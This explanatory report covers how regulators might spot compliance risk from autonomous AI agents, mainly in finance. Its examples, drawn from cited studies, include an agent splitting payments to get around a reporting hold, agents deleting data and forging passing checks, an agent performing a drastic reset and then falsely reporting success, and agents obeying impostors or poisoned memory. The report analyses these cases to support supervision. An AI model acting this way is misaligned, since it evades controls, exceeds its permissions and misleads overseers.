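# Autonomous AI agents and how regulators can detect compliance risk before failure

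## AI agents and how regulators supervise the firms that use them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out with software tools. Given one instruction, an agent can look up a record, fill in a form, send a payment and check that it arrived, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions one at a time. Banks, insurers and other regulated companies now use agents or are trying them out, often with little human review of the individual steps.

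Those companies answer to regulators, the public authorities that set or enforce the rules for an activity. A regulator rarely watches a firm at work and learns what happened mostly after the event, from forms, visits, complaints and the firm's own reports. This arrangement works less well when firms use agents, because a regulator that wants to prevent harm has to notice rising risk before anyone breaks a rule. Many of the examples come from finance because financial supervisors have written about agents in unusual detail, but the difficulty arises wherever a regulated organisation hands work to an agent.

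### The working cycle of an agent

An agent receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, picks a tool and uses it, reads the results and revises its plan. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the cycle in similar terms. The tools may be databases, other AI models or interfaces that let one program operate another. The cycle repeats until the agent treats the goal as met or something stops it.

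Suppose a customer writes to her bank that it charged her a £15 account fee twice in March, and asks for a refund. The bank has given its agent a standing goal of resolving fee complaints in line with the refund policy. The agent plans to find the account, confirm the double charge, refund it and reply. It queries the account database and finds two £15 charges, but one is February's fee, posted late. Because the bank didn't charge the March fee twice, the agent has to change its plan. It opens the refund policy, which allows a refund of a fee posted late only if the fee pushed the account into overdraft, so it checks the daily balances in the database. The February fee did cause an overdraft, which led to an £8 overdraft charge. The policy covers that charge too, so the agent sends £23 through the payment tool, reads the confirmation, writes to the customer and closes the case.

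The bank set the goal, but the agent chose that sequence of steps itself and would have chosen a different one for another customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, calls the power to set the goal "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, and the power to choose the steps "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent.

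The division matters to a regulator because many rules govern how a firm reaches its goals. A bank can clear its backlog of fee complaints by paying the valid ones or by sending discouraging replies until customers give up, but a rule on fair treatment forbids the second method.

This problem was less serious with older kinds of automation. When software only analyses and recommends, a human still decides, although Reed and colleagues warn that people drift into approving whatever the software recommends. Self-driving cars act without approval, but they perform one known activity, and an authority can test and certify them for it before they reach the road. Agents are general-purpose, so the same underlying system may handle refunds this month and loan enquiries the next, and testing it for one use gives limited assurance about another.

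Firms have always been responsible for what their employees do, but Reed and colleagues think AI agents differ too much from employees to be treated as additional staff. They argue that an agent may mistake a correlation for a cause, that its tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways that are hard to spot, and that its explanation for a decision need not reflect how it reached that decision. The last point matters most for supervision, because a supervisor who asks a clerk why she refused a refund can normally treat her answer as evidence. The difference is partly one of degree, since employees also misremember and sometimes lie.

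Many firms divide the work further by using a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages, share files or hand work to one another. One agent might sort the bank's incoming mail, another apply the refund policy and a third make payments. The system's components are these agents and anything else that can influence another part, such as a model, a tool, a memory store, or a human or automatic reviewer. If the policy agent wrongly writes "approved" in the case file, the payment agent may have no other basis for deciding whether to pay. An agent may also bring in other agents as assistants while it works, so the firm does not always know every component beforehand.

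### Developer, integrator and firm

In the example, a developer rather than the bank probably trained the model. An integrator then adapted it for a particular use, such as customer service in retail banking, and connected it to the necessary tools. The firm is the regulated organisation that uses the resulting system, and the customer had no part in producing it. A chain may include several integrators, and a large firm may do its own integration.

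The names for these roles vary enough to cause confusion. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, calls the developer the "provider" and the firm the "deployer", while Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the integrator.

Financial firms now normally depend on outside suppliers for AI. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms had built internal workflows on another organisation's foundation model, a large general model trained once for many uses. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI in the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported to the two authorities. Among systems that the firms classed as highly material,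 the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Computer Weekly reported that two-thirds of more than 1,000 respondents told Capgemini, an IT services company with an interest in the answer, that they use external partners for AI expertise and cloud platforms.

The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how it is used. Most regulation still places the main responsibility on the firm, which knows how it uses the model but knows little about those weaknesses.

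### The ordinary tools of supervision

Supervision is a regulator's continuing oversight of firms. In finance, it starts before a firm opens, because the firm needs permission to operate. For example, the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits anyone from carrying on the activities it covers without authorisation or an exemption. Other regimes, such as data protection, regulate an activity without licensing everyone who does it.

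The rules a firm must follow once it is operating come in two broad kinds. Outcome rules set a result and let the firm choose the method. EU data protection law works this way, and an organisation cannot avoid it by blaming its software. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because whoever deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

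Process rules prescribe conduct. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to follow the developer's instructions, maintain competent human oversight, manage the quality of input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge. A regulator can check most of this fairly easily, for example by confirming that the logs exist. Whether these steps prevent harm depends on how well lawmakers anticipated the risks.

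In practice, the two kinds of rule differ less than they appear to. Regulators publish guidance on how to reach an outcome, and they tend to treat a firm that followed it more leniently. Reed and colleagues conclude that the working standard becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee. For a firm that uses agents, this shifts attention from what the agent did to what the firm did beforehand to control it.

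To find out whether firms comply, regulators rely on a few long-established sources:

- A **periodic return** is a standard form on which a firm reports figures such as its capital or the number of complaints it received, usually monthly, quarterly or yearly.
- In an **examination**, the regulator's staff go through files and systems and question managers. The largest banks see examiners often, while a small firm may wait years between visits.
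- An **incident report** is a firm's notice that something has gone wrong, such as an outage or a leak of customer data.

The last stage is enforcement. A regulator can order a firm to stop or fix something, fine it or, where it grants permission to operate, withdraw that permission. Italy's data protection authority, for example, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. In UK finance, senior managers can be penalised personally. Some authorities also give credit for candour. The UK's Information Commissioner, for example, says it considers whether an organisation reported its own failure.

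Compliance risk is the chance that a firm's activity, including what its agents do, will break a rule that binds the firm. In the refund example, it is the chance that the agent turns down customers whom the bank has a duty to repay. A count of wrongly refused customers measures breaches that have already happened, whereas a leading indicator changes before a breach happens. If human checkers used to correct 2% of the agent's draft refusals and now correct 6%, the bank has a warning while the checkers are still catching the errors. A figure that changes without any breach following is not a leading indicator, and tracking it wastes a supervisor's time. A near miss is an event that could have caused a breach or harm but did not, either because something stopped it or by luck. For example, the agent tries to send £2,300 instead of £23, and a payment limit blocks the transfer. Ordinary regulatory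 returns have little room for leading indicators or near misses.

### How many firms use agents

Published counts of agents in finance vary widely. The Cambridge researchers surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% reported using agentic AI at the pilot stage or beyond. Their report also cites a different count by the chip company NVIDIA. The Bank of England and the FCA received survey answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents.

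| Survey | What the firm reported | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Agentic AI at pilot stage or beyond | 52% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | Agentic AI beyond the pilot stage | 23% |
| NVIDIA | Using or assessing agentic AI | 42% |
| NVIDIA | Agents in production | 21% |
| Bank of England and FCA | Any AI agent deployed | 80% |
| Bank of England and FCA | Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
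| Bank of England and FCA | Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Bank of England and FCA | Agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of "agent". The UK figure of 80% matches the share of firms that use agents for decision support, where the system assembles material and a human decides. Such a system would not qualify under Reed and colleagues' description, in which an agent acts directly on outside systems. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, describes agents as planning and executing complex goals independently. Decision support does not fit that description well either. If only fully independent systems count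 as agents, the figure is 2%. The categories overlap, so adding their shares does not give a reliable total.

People count AI agents loosely. The Bank of England, for example, has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, its chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. With about one agent for every three employees, the current count presumably includes many small assistants that individual employees use and few systems like the refund agent.

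Reported adoption rates also depend on which firms are sampled. The Cambridge survey was voluntary and spread partly through LinkedIn, and its report acknowledges that firms keen on AI were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the reported rate of agent use. The relatively high share of small institutions in the sample would lower it, because firms with fewer than 50 employees reported less use of agents (47%) than larger ones (57%). Estimates of AI use in general show how much sampling alone can change a result. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites one official survey that put adoption at 21% of firms in finance and real estate, and another that put it at around 75% of financial firms.

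The Cambridge and NVIDIA surveys give nearly the same figure for firms that regularly use agents, a little over a fifth. The share is lower for sensitive work in the UK, where DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of respondents used agents, or planned to within a year, for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. A firm using the refund agent, which decides a customer's claim and pays it, would be in that group. This figure is more useful to a supervisor than a headline figure of 52% or 80%, which hides how few firms use or plan to use agents for sensitive work.

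### Evidence about the past

Most regulators lack even these figures for their own industries. Of 120 financial authorities that answered the Cambridge researchers' question, 24% collect data on AI adoption by firms, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. The UK has better data than most, but its survey appears only every second year. For 2026, UK authorities also planned to pay closer attention to AI risks in their regular conversations with firms, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

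Reed and colleagues describe regulatory oversight as "mainly retrospective" and dependent on what the firm chooses to analyse and hand over. That was tolerable when conduct changed slowly. A bank that wanted to treat complaints differently had to rewrite a manual and retrain its staff, which took months and left records. An AI agent's conduct can change in an afternoon if the developer replaces the model, the integrator edits the agent's instructions or somebody alters a database it reads. Its conduct can also change without any of these events, as its interactions accumulate.

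Most of the evidence that reaches a supervisor describes what firms did weeks or months ago, but their AI agents may have started behaving differently within the last few hours. If the refund agent handles 500 complaints a day and starts misreading the policy on the first morning of a quarter, it will have decided about 45,000 cases before the quarter ends and the bank starts to fill in its return.

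## How a series of permitted steps ends in a breach

A refund agent that misreads its policy makes the same mistake every day, so a supervisor who checked a few dozen of its files would probably notice. Other breaches are harder to find because each action behind them was permitted and looked reasonable at the time. Small errors can add up over a long task, and lawful actions can combine into an unlawful one. An agent's behaviour can also change gradually during use, or it can put its goal ahead of a rule.

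### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that an agent complies with the rules at each step with probability 0.998, and that the steps are independent, so a breach at one step does not change the chance of a breach at another. The probability that a task of *n* steps contains no breach is then 0.998^*n*, or about 0.905 for 50 steps. A firm that runs 10,000 such 50-step tasks should expect about 950 of them to contain at least one breach, even though only one step in 500 goes wrong on average.

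*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, treats the independence of errors at different steps as a useful starting assumption that the evidence does not confirm. The clearest evidence against it comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,518 recorded runs of agents repairing software, operating computers and analysing biological data. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These were mistakes in carrying out a task, which need not break any law, so the rates do not carry over to compliance, but compliance breaches may well cluster in the same way.

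Errors cluster because an agent builds on its own earlier work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption stays in the agent's working record, where later steps reuse it as if it were correct. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's account. It can then check the balance accurately, apply the policy correctly and still refuse a valid claim, leaving a file that looks consistent throughout.

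How this clustering affects the 950 tasks depends on what the 0.2% chance of a breach measures. The table compares four assumptions for the same 10,000 tasks. The 40% is invented, but it is close to the figure Rahman and colleagues found for software.

| Assumption | Tasks with a breach | Breaching steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent, with a 0.2% chance of a breach at each | 950 | 1,000 |
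| The average is still 0.2%, but the chance is 40% straight after a breach | 590 | 1,000 |
| The chance is 0.2% after a compliant step and 40% after a breach | 950 | 1,640 |
| The average is 0.2%, but a task breaches the rules at every step or at none | 20 | 1,000 |

Correlation between errors concentrates the breaches in fewer tasks if the average rate stays fixed. If 0.2% is only the chance of a fresh error, correlation leads to more errors in each affected task but doesn't change how many tasks are affected. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation. However, when a single bad step counts as failure, correlation alone cannot produce that result, and the chance of a fresh error must also rise as the task goes on.

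Spot checks can miss errors that are concentrated in a few tasks. If errors were independent, a supervisor would expect to find nine or ten affected tasks in a random sample of 100. If each task had errors at either every step or none, there would be an 82% chance that the sample contained no affected tasks.

Reading the end of each record does not help much either. Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. The first mistake is a better warning, since agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained one, but it is hard to find. When the researchers asked six leading AI models to locate it, none succeeded in more than a third of the runs, although a much smaller model trained for the purpose did better. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. *The Horizon Gap* cites one study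 of coding agents in which the records contained measurable warning signs before the failure.

Some environments expose errors without a reviewer. The software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, largely because failing tests revealed the errors. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had no comparable way to confirm a fix. A payment limit gives the refund agent similar feedback. But a letter that wrongly discourages a customer from claiming produces no error message, so the firm has to look for that mistake itself. The firm can do this only if it or its integrator records every step, and a regulator sees that record only on request.

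### Lawful actions that are unlawful together

Suppose a firm must report any payment of 10,000 or more, and the law counts linked payments as one. The firm tells its agent to pay a supplier 27,000 by the end of the day. The agent tries to send the full amount, but the payment system holds it until an employee completes the report. The agent still has to meet the deadline and finds that smaller payments go through immediately, so it sends three payments of 9,000. The payment tool accepts each one because the agent has permission to pay this supplier and the amount is below the threshold. The supplier receives the right sum on time, but nobody files the required report.

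A series of actions can breach a rule even when every individual check works as designed. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give the example of an agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. They argue that ordinary permission systems miss such sequences because they judge each action separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. Their paper is theoretical, and its proposal to block actions when estimated hidden risk is too high has had no empirical test. But a rule about totals needs a record of earlier actions whether or not that proposal works.

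Tighter permissions are the usual remedy for a misbehaving agent, and they work well against some dangers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is only a request to the model. Giving the agent a tool that cannot delete anything offers much stronger protection. But an agent that pays suppliers needs a payment tool, and the three transfers use only that tool. The paper also cites a survey of attacks on agents, which found that existing defences do not prevent harm done entirely within granted permissions.

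A running total for each recipient would reveal the split. After the second payment the total is 18,000, and the firm can still stop the third and file the report. If the law forbids the splitting itself, the firm has to act sooner, for example by checking the agent's list of planned payments before any money moves. A running total will also flag innocent cases, such as three separate invoices that fall due on the same day, so someone has to check the reason for the payments.

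The paying firm is best placed to add up the three transfers because they all appear in its own ledger. A bank can do the same if it handles all three, but if each goes through a different bank, none of the banks would see anything unusual. The model's developer sees even less because it normally has no access to the ledger. A regulator could find the pattern in transaction data, provided that it collects individual payments rather than quarterly totals, which would hide the split.

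### Drift while the agent is in use

An agent keeps notes, files and records of past conversations, and as these accumulate they can change how it behaves. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles security alerts. An attacker plants a note in its memory that a certain type of alert is always harmless, and the agent then keeps suppressing valid warnings, although its model and tools have not changed. A long run of false alarms might lead an agent to write the same note itself.

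Nannini and colleagues call this kind of change "runtime behavioural drift". The term covers several kinds of change that EU law may treat differently. An agent that chooses among documented tools or looks up documents stays within its original approval if the developer foresaw and tested that behaviour. An agent whose underlying model keeps learning from customer data may need a new assessment, unless the developer planned and tested for this. The hardest cases are the unplanned ones, in which accumulated memory shifts the agent's behaviour or the agent combines its tools to do work outside its documented purpose.

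The legal question is whether the drift amounts to a "substantial modification". Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the AI Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that this idea comes from product law written for separate events, such as a software update released on a known date. Because drift has no such date, an agent may move far from its assessed behaviour before anyone asks whether it needs assessing again.

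Answering that question requires telling drift apart from ordinary variation. Suppose the refund agent normally refuses 30% of its 500 daily complaints. Chance alone will often move the daily figure by two percentage points, so one day at 33% is weak evidence of drift. A full week at 33% would be very unlikely by chance, but the cause might still be a change in the complaints rather than in the agent.

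Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend that developers save dated copies of an agent's tools, memory and policy settings, continuously compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and set thresholds for reassessing it. With the saved copies, a firm could run the same set of past complaints through last month's version and today's. If many of the decisions differ, a change in the mix of complaints cannot be the reason.

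They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. This is their interpretation, and it applies only to high-risk systems. They classify customer-service agents as high-risk only when the agents feed into decisions such as those on credit or insurance, so the refund agent would normally not qualify. General-purpose systems may qualify more often. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions and contracts. Under the draft, a disclaimer is not enough if the other material suggests that those uses are feasible.

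Drift can also occur within a single long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it summarizes the earlier work. *The Horizon Gap* describes research in which this summarizing silently removed safety rules the agent had received at the start. A rule that has not yet come up looks irrelevant to the task, so the summary leaves it out. This is one of the easier problems to catch, because the integrator can have software check after each summary that the rules are still there.

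There is little evidence on how quickly drift begins. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows by Rath, in which task success fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. If one complaint counts as one interaction, the refund agent would reach 73 within a few hours, although real workflows may behave differently from simulated ones. The firm and its integrator hold the memory and the daily figures, so they could see the change first. A developer that supplies only the model may see neither. A regulator can at least ask whether the firm has a baseline and what level of change triggers a review.

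### Putting the goal ahead of a rule

In the payment example, the agent found a way around a rule because the rule delayed its task. Reed and colleagues warn more generally that an agent may place its user's aims above the interests of customers, or escape a constraint that hinders its goal. An agent can do this without any hostile purpose if somebody measures its progress toward the goal but nobody checks whether it follows the rule.

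Rahman and colleagues found examples in runs that had passed their final test. One agent ran out of disk space while building a piece of software and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded and the agent passed the test. Other agents made up a result or forged a passing check. This is called reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

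The researchers' audit identified 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in a long run, when the agent was short of space or other resources. That is few for a collection of this size, but the usual measure of success would not have revealed the unsafe actions in solved runs.

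An obstacle followed by an unusual workaround is therefore a useful warning. In the payment example, the warning is a held transfer of 27,000 followed within minutes by a smaller one to the same supplier. The firm can find such pairs in its logs if it records blocked attempts as well as completed actions. Searching the logs for dangerous words is a poor substitute, since a simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in the audit.

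### Two weeks with agents in a live laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from benchmark tasks, in which agents rarely deal with other people. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested agents in a more realistic setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory files, messaging and software tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, shared chat servers with people and other agents, and could run commands on their own virtual machines and edit their own instructions.

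One of the eleven cases shows how an agent can focus on one goal and neglect everything else. A researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. After further pressure, it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked the researcher to confirm twice. It then reset the set-up, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

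Five other cases involved people who had no authority over the agent or who lied about having it:

- Agents followed strangers' instructions, and one handed over a list of 124 emails.
- An agent refused to reveal a social security number but passed on the full email that contained it.
- A researcher took the owner's display name, opened a new private chat and persuaded an agent to delete its own files and hand over administrative access.
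- An agent adopted a set of rules stored in an online document that a researcher could edit. Later edits led it to remove people from the chat server, and it shared the document with another agent.
- An impostor persuaded an agent to email a defamatory accusation to its contacts. The researchers ran this case after the two weeks had ended.

In two further cases, agents wasted resources. In one, two agents kept up a pointless conversation for at least nine days, and in the other, ten large attachments overloaded a mail server. In another case, a researcher used guilt to extract one concession after another until the agent stopped answering other users. One agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects broke off with an unexplained error, which the researchers traced to the model's supplier. In the remaining case, which went fairly well, one agent taught another to download research papers.

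In the email case, Ash gave a usable warning when it described the reset as drastic before carrying it out. But it sought confirmation from the person who wanted the email deleted, and the owner learned of the plan too late. A request for approval protects a firm only if it reaches somebody with the authority to refuse. The false report of success was a second warning sign, which recurred in several cases. Owners could detect it by checking the system itself, but a regulator that received only the agent's account would have had no reason to doubt it.

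Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example, and did not try to estimate their frequency. The agents were early prototypes with unusually broad permissions, the participants were trying to break them, and people started most of the actions. The paper also describes five unsuccessful attacks, including one in which an agent repeatedly refused to forge an email sender's address.

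Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the study to support the claim that an agent without adaptive controls will cross some safety limit within hundreds of operations of the first sign of trouble. The eleven cases cannot support that figure, because the researchers chose them for what went wrong and did not document every failed attempt.

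## When one deviation affects a whole group of agents

Suppose the bank runs several dozen refund agents that share a file of working notes. One finds that it closes complaints faster if it skips the check on daily balances, and writes in the file that the check is unnecessary. The note may have no effect, or most of the agents may be refusing valid claims by the next day. The outcome depends on how many agents read the note, how many follow it, and how soon somebody corrects it.

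### A reproduction number for agents

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhuque Lab, a security group within the Chinese technology company Tencent, compares this kind of spread to an epidemic and divides it into three processes. In "mutation", an agent deviates without having seen a bad example. In "contagion", other agents receive the unsafe plan through a message, file or shared tool and act on it. In "recovery", an affected agent corrects itself, or somebody isolates or resets it. The underlying model stays the same throughout. The deviation is in the text that an agent is working from, so a corrected agent can pick it up again.

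Like small errors over a long task, rare first deviations become likely once agents have made enough decisions. How far a deviation then spreads is a separate matter, which a simple reproduction number describes:

R = contacts per round × chance of adoption × rounds before correction

R is the average number of further agents that each affected agent affects, and a round is one cycle in which agents read each other's work. Suppose, for illustration, that an affected agent reaches six others per round, each has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, and correction takes three rounds. R is then 6 × 0.10 × 3 = 1.8, so one affected agent leads on average to 1.8 more, then 3.2, then 5.8. Halving the chance of adoption lowers R to 0.9, and the spread dies out.

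The formula agrees with the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model. They multiply the chance of adoption by the expected number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it recovers. That number equals contacts per round times the number of rounds. When R is below 1, their model also gives the expected total number of affected agents, including the first, as 1/(1 − R).

| Situation | Contacts per round | Adoption | Rounds | R | Expected total affected |
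|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 10% | 3 | 1.8 | Can keep growing |
| Adoption halved | 6 | 5% | 3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Contacts halved | 3 | 10% | 3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Faster correction | 6 | 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Slower correction | 6 | 10% | 8 | 4.8 | Can keep growing |

An R just below 1 still allows considerable damage, because ten refund agents can wrongly refuse many customers before the behaviour disappears. The formula does not include how often first deviations occur, so a firm that makes them rarer will have fewer outbreaks, but each one will spread just as far.

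An average can also hide a vulnerable group. Suppose half the agents run on a model with an R of 0.2, the other half run on a model with an R of 1.6, and neither half reads the other's notes. The average is 0.9, but the behaviour spreads through the second half. For mixed groups, Wu and colleagues therefore put the effect of each type of agent on every other type into a matrix and use its largest eigenvalue, which is 1.6 here.

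The threshold at 1 is less sharp in practice than in the formula. With an R of 1.8, the first agent makes 18 contacts. If each is with a different agent and adoptions are independent, there is a 15% chance that nobody adopts the behaviour and about a 25% chance that the spread eventually dies out by luck. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) simulated groups of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when an error reached at least seven of them. In one set of simulations, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6% at an R of 1.20. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copied cheating more readily the more of it they saw.

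### Evidence on adoption

Wu and colleagues measured one step in this process, when an agent acts on unsafe work it has received. They built 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases, and tested four models on them. The agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of runs on normal tasks and in 40–95% of runs after exposure to another agent's unsafe work.

The agents were also more likely to take a harmful action after this exposure than when researchers asked for it directly. The rate rose from 40% to 85% for one model and from 10% to 40% for another. A test of whether an agent refuses harmful requests may therefore overstate how well it resists a bad example.

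The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves, so the study did not observe a spontaneous cascade, in which one agent deviates unprompted and others pass the behaviour on. They also ran each scenario only once per condition. With 20 runs, even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14%. The benchmark covers a single handoff, so it cannot be used to estimate R. But if adoption were 40% in real use, R would reach 1 if each affected agent reached only 2.5 others before correction.

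Many agents can also fail together without the failure spreading from one to another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents running on the same model independently made the same choice. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Blocking contact between agents does not prevent such failures, which could also affect separate firms that use the same model.

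The two kinds of failure need different responses. If the refund agents all start refusing more claims at the same moment, including agents that haven't read any of the others' notes, the bank should look for a shared cause such as a model update. If the refusals spread as agents read each other's notes, isolating the affected agents will help.

### Diffusion of responsibility in agent teams

Recovery requires someone to notice a problem and act on it. In a team, each agent may leave that to another, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility when people do it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

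In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

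The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from a test of the single agent, or even from a test of the same team on different work.

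To find the cause, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw that it was harmful, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, teams did all three less often than single agents. At least one agent saw the harm in only about 27% of team runs on that task and 7% on the news task. Agents that saw a problem sometimes argued that it was acceptable or that somebody else should fix it.

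Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the news result could be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned the team designs but not the behaviours, so even the 84% figure does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

They then tried various changes to the team. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points. The sepsis figures refer to the share of cases caught, and the news figures to the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

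| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification and gave it to everyone before dividing up the work. Naming a lead helped greatly on the sepsis task but hardly at all on the news task, while the specification had a modest effect on both. Only the two together came close to restoring single-agent behaviour consistently. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise one model's team above the single agent's score.

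Having agents review each other's work often failed to close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems across the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap. A firm that tells its supervisor "our agents check each other" has therefore offered little assurance. The supervisor should ask which component has to test the whole process, and whether that component can change or stop the others' work.

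Firms usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, because an agent that interferes elsewhere creates risks of its own. But in the refund system, the mail agent can sort correctly, the policy agent can apply its instructions and the payment agent can pay every approved claim, while no component checks whether customers receive the money they are owed.

### Separate users and shared resources

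The agents in those teams worked toward a common goal. Agents that serve different people have no such goal, although they may depend on the same budget, calendar or queue. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

The teams did worse overall in every setting, even when their agents could exchange messages. The size of the gap varied with the model and the task:

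- **Shared computing budget:** teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.
- **Queue for software changes:** Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best possible value before a deadline, compared with 92% for the coordinator.
- **Fully booked clinic:** when information about urgent patients arrived in several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator.
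- **Group orders and bookings:** the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Lack of information explains only part of this. When information was scattered, the Opus 5 clinic teams failed to book some patients, but for 80% of those patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In the computing task, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

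In the group orders, the problem was often timing. The agent that placed the order was sent the user's request in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but received it before ordering in only 47–67%. A record that one agent sent another a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning could affect the decision.

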